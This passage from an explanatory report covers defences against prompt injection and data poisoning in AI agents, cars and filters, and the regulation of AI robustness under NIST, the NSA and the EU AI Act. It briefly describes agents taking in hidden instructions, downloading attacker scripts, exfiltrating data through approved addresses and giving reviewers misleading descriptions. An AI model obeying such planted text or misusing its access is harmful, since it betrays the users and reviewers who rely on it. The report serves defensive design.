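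Attackers can also exploit ordinary software bugs in agents. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) describes a flaw that researchers disclosed in September 2026 in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. The agents were supposed to install only a specific, reviewed version of a plugin, but they never checked that the code they received matched it. An attacker could therefore run code on the user's machine without fooling a model, so robustness training would not have helped.

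The evidence supports treating hidden instructions as a practical threat to agents, though public records of serious damage are still scarce, and even scarcer for poisoned training data. The agents that learned a download command from poisoned web text, and the attempts to poison real crawlers, show that parts of the attack work, but nobody has publicly documented a criminal taking over a deployed agent by poisoning its training data.

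### Safeguards that work even if the model is fooled

Even attacks with a low success rate can cause regular incidents. Suppose a company's agents read a million outside documents a day, and ten of them contain hidden instructions. If 0.5 per cent of those attacks succeed, the company will suffer about 18 successful attacks a year. A more robust model would reduce the number of successful attacks. The company can also limit the damage from each one, which helps just as much when the cause is a backdoor or an ordinary error.

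Least privilege means giving the agent only the access its task requires. An agent that fixes a website's layout doesn't need the customer database or the password for publishing releases. In 2025 the programmer Simon Willison named three things that are dangerous in combination: access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send data out. Removing any one of them prevents an outsider from stealing data through hidden instructions. It also makes the agent less useful, since developers often want an agent because it can read their email, search the web and act on both. Somebody also has to set up the permissions and keep them current. An agent can still misuse the access it needs, for example by writing a security flaw into the code it was asked to produce.

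A sandbox enforces such limits from outside the model. The agent runs in a container or virtual machine that holds a copy of the project but not the developer's other files, and it can connect only to approved addresses. This would block a command to download a script from an unknown server. Sandboxes take work to maintain, and they interrupt tasks that need a new package or a live service. Developers tired of the interruptions may approve more addresses, and an attacker can sometimes send stolen data through an approved one. The sandbox no longer offers protection once a developer copies the agent's code out and runs it elsewhere.

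A developer can require a person's approval for risky actions, such as deleting files, publishing software or sending money. This works best when requests are rare. If an agent makes 100 requests a day and one in 10,000 is malicious, the reviewer will see a malicious request about once every 100 working days, and by then may have stopped reading requests before approving them. A good sandbox makes many of these requests unnecessary. Anthropic reported in 2025 that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84 per cent when its own staff used Claude Code.

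How well approval works also depends on what the reviewer can see. A request to install a package may look routine even if the package is malicious. The reviewer should therefore see the exact command and the package's origin as well as the agent's description, because hidden instructions can make that description misleading.

Independent checks compare the model's output with something an attacker is unlikely to have corrupted in the same way. A car can compare the speed limit it reads with a digital map, and reject 85 on a road where the map lists 35. A software team can run tests and security scanners on an agent's code before merging it. Every check adds cost and produces false alarms. For instance, a map may omit temporary limits at roadworks, and a car that always followed the map would ignore them. A second model is a weaker check than a map, because attacks on one model often work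 on others.

Rollback restores an earlier state after something goes wrong. This takes little extra work for code, because version control already stores every change, but a large database needs frequent backups. Rollback works only if the agent can't delete the backups and someone notices the attack before the last clean one expires. Some harm can't be reversed, such as a car crash or the theft of a customer's medical records, though a company can cancel a stolen password.

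The three settings therefore need different combinations of safeguards. A car can't wait for approval or undo its actions, so its safety depends on independent sensors, cautious driving when those sensors disagree, and the human driver if there is one. A filter handles too many messages for people to review them all, but it can pass uncertain ones to experts, as the phishing detector did. Coding agents can use all five safeguards, because most of their work can wait a few minutes for a check.

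### What official bodies ask for

The US taxonomy from NIST, by Vassilev and colleagues, is voluntary. It lists defences and their limitations, and leaves organisations to decide how much risk to accept. Its advice on hidden instructions matches the approach above. Since no current defence stops every attack, it suggests that developers design applications on the assumption that an attack may succeed, for example by giving fewer permissions to models that handle untrusted text.

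In May 2025 the US National Security Agency and other agencies from the United States, Australia, New Zealand and Britain published guidance called *AI Data Security*. The guidance, also voluntary, recommends that organisations record where data came from, verify it with cryptographic hashes, digitally sign approved changes, restrict who can edit it and regularly reassess the risks. It also covers the expired-domain and timed-edit attacks that Carlini and colleagues described. These measures would prevent much tampering, though hashes would not reveal a data-ordering attack.

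The European Union has made robustness a legal duty for some AI systems. *Article 15* of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, developers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, tampering with pretrained components and adversarial examples. Backup systems and fail-safe plans outside the model can count towards robustness. The article sets no minimum robust accuracy or perturbation budget. Nolte and colleagues, in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify shortcomings in these provisions and call for closer links between the legal terms and machine-learning research.

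These duties don't apply yet. The EU postponed them in an amendment that it signed on 8 July 2026 and that came into force on 27 July, days before the original deadline for many systems. According to the text published by the Council of the European Union (2026), the dates are now:

| High-risk systems | Article 15 applies from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
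| Products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Systems on the market before these dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. A company that follows an official harmonised standard can presume that it meets the corresponding legal requirement. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a guide last updated in October 2026, reports that only one standard for high-risk systems had appeared by then, and it covers quality management. Until a standard covers robustness or cybersecurity, developers have to judge for themselves what "appropriate" means.

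Article 15 will also have less effect on the three settings than its wording suggests. The Act groups cars with products that have their own safety laws, so Article 15 doesn't bind carmakers directly, even though *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*, published by the European transport partnership ERTICO, lists vehicle safety components among the systems covered from August 2028. Instead, the EU must take the article's requirements into account when it writes new rules for vehicles. Ordinary email filters and general coding agents are not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025, including adversarial testing and protecting the model against theft and tampering. Those duties fall on the model's developer, but the developer's customer often decides whether to give an agent a shell and passwords.
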